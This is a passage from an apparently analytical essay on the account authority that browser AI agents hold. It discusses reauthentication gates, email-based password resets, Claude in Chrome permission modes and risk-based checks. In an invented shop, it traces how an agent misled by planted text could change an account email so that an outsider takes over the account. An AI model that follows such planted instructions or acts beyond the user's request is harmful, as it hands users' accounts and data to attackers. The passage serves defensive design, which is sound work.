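The assumption about the mailbox matters far more than any of these. Wang and colleagues tested 48 sites with passwords in 2024, and 43 of them let users reset the password with only an emailed code or link when no second factor was on. At that rate, an agent that can read the user's mail could set a new password on about 18 of the 20 accounts.

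The figure of 1 to 3 also counts only what an agent could do in one round. An agent without access to the mailbox might still change the email address, then take the remaining steps. That would be possible on about 14 of the 20 if the 2018 rate still held and applied to accounts with passwords. Neither condition is safe to assume, so 14 should not be read as an estimate. The true number could be almost anywhere between 1 and 14, and a current audit of email changes would narrow that range more than another audit of password forms.

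### The agent's own rules

Developers of browser agents add their own restrictions. Anthropic offers an extension that lets its Claude models work inside the user's own Chrome browser. One of the permissions the extension requests at installation lets Claude click buttons, type text and take screenshots, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* (August 2026).

Users choose among three permission modes. In manual mode, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* (August 2026), Claude pauses before each action and the user presses Allow or Deny. A help page from June describes another arrangement, in which the user approves a plan and Claude then works within it on its own. Anthropic says there that Claude still checks with the user before sensitive steps such as downloading a file or entering sensitive information into a page, which presumably includes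 typing a password. Claude can't make purchases, create accounts or execute trades. The page's examples of prohibited actions don't include changing an email address or deleting an account, but it refers readers to a fuller list.

These arrangements change quickly. The June page also describes a newer side panel, based on Anthropic's Cowork product, in which Claude doesn't offer a plan for approval and may ask only a question or two before it starts. According to Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide*, by the end of August this panel was standard on two of the paid plans and on its way to a third, so users who relied on seeing Claude's plan first may no longer see one.

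Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* (July 2026) also describes defences against planted text. Anthropic trains Claude to recognise and refuse malicious instructions, and separate classifiers scan what Claude reads for likely attacks. Other developers write their own rules for their agents, which may be stricter or looser than Anthropic's.

This kind of pause is useful, and in one way it's better than a website's "Are you sure?" box. An agent can click that box itself, but it shouldn't be able to press Allow in its own side panel, so a person has to look at the request. That may be all the protection a user needs when their agent has misunderstood an instruction.

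But the site doesn't enforce the agent's pause for approval. It receives a request with a valid cookie, which doesn't show whether anybody approved the action. A different agent in the same browser, the same agent in a more permissive mode, or a thief with a copy of the cookie could send the same request without asking. The pause also depends on the agent correctly judging that an action is sensitive, whereas a site that requires a password to change the email address asks for it every time.

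In the invented shop, an agent that refuses to make purchases can still complete five of the six actions. Even if it also asks before typing any password, it can change the email address for an outsider, because that involves neither a purchase nor a password. The outsider can then reset the password, export the data and delete the account, and none of the agent's rules would apply. A rule that made the agent ask before changing an email address would do more good than the ban on purchases, at least in this shop. If the user refused, the agent could complete only two actions, the same number as if the shop had a gate.

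### Checks that nobody can see

The estimates above include only what auditors could observe, and a site may run checks that auditors never triggered. An agent that clicks too quickly, or goes straight to the security settings, might trigger a prompt that no study recorded. Wang and colleagues left risk-based checks out of their study because sites often deliberately hide how they work. If such checks are common, the calculation overstates what an agent can do.

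Risk-based checks probably stop some agents, especially those that run on a developer's servers and connect from an unfamiliar address. There is less reason to expect them to stop an agent in the user's own browser. *Evaluation of Risk-based Re-Authentication Methods* describes checks that run while somebody is entering a password and use features such as the internet address and the type of browser. An agent in an open session doesn't enter a password, and its address and browser are the user's. Such checks also don't seem to be universal. *SoK*, a 2024 review by Blessing, Anderson and colleagues of how people log in to websites and recover their accounts, cites a 2021 survey in which about 22% of 208 popular sites appeared to use some form of them.

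To account for hidden checks, one can compute the effective authority twice, once as if the check never appeared and once as if it always did. If the shop has a hidden check that sometimes demands the password before an email change, the result is six actions without the check and two with it. The shop's staff can see how often the check appears, so they may know where in that range the real number falls, but the user can't know and would be unwise to count on the lower figure.

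### Users who want the agent to do it

Many people will install an agent to manage their account settings. Someone who is moving house or leaving an email provider may have to update their address on forty accounts and would be glad to hand over the job. Every reauthentication prompt interrupts that job. People who find a keyboard hard to use may lose the most, because an agent helps them most and prompts are hardest for them to answer.

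This is a real drawback, but users can still delegate gated actions. They can tell the agent to change the address, then enter the password when the site requires it. The gate stops the agent from making the change when the user hasn't asked for it. A logged-in session doesn't provide that protection, because it lets the agent take any ungated action. A user who wants help with a delivery address also lets the agent change the email address, if that is ungated too.

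Requiring reauthentication is also less of a burden than it first seems, because few actions need it. In the shop, requiring it only for the email change blocked the agent from four actions. The agent could still order things and update the delivery address, which people are likely to delegate every week.

Sites could build an interface for users who regularly want to delegate sensitive changes to software. The one that Krause and colleagues propose for password managers would run only when the user starts it and would limit how often software can use it. A similar interface for agents could let the user approve a single change at one site, which the user can't do by giving the agent a session or a saved password.

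### When the agent can reach the password or the code

A reauthentication prompt may seem pointless if the browser autofills the password or the agent can read an emailed code in another tab. According to *Evaluation of Risk-based Re-Authentication Methods*, some services put registration codes in the subject line, where an agent could read them without opening the email.

The objection is correct for that user and that agent. The calculation gives the same result, since a saved password belongs in C₀ and a password gate then removes nothing. One person who answered *How effective is re-entering your password to enable high risk functions*, a question on a security forum, argues that this isn't a weakness of the gate, because users choose whether to store their passwords in the browser. That's partly fair, but few people can have had an agent in mind when they made that choice.

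Reauthentication still stops a thief who has only a stolen session, as the same answer points out, so a site shouldn't drop it because it fails against some agents. Whether it stops a given agent also depends on the user, who can run the agent in a separate browser profile with no saved passwords and no access to a mailbox. That precaution works only if the site requires reauthentication. In the shop, keeping the agent out of the mailbox achieves nothing while the agent can change the account's email address without reauthenticating.

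Sites can also ask for something that isn't in the browser. A code from an authenticator app on the phone is usually enough. A passkey may also work if it requires a fingerprint each time it is used, which Blessing and colleagues list among the protections that smartphone makers have added. They warn that many people's passkeys are copied to a cloud account and are then only as safe as that account. This helps a thief who breaks into the cloud account more than it helps an agent on a laptop, which can't supply a fingerprint.

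None of the 50 sites that Wang and colleagues tested relied on passkeys alone, and a user who can't supply a passkey normally falls back on a password or a code. If a site also accepts a password for reauthentication, an agent with the saved password can use it and avoid the fingerprint check. To prevent this, the site would have to require the passkey from everyone who has set one up. It would also need a slower way for people who have lost their device to regain access, such as a delay of several days with notices sent to the phone.
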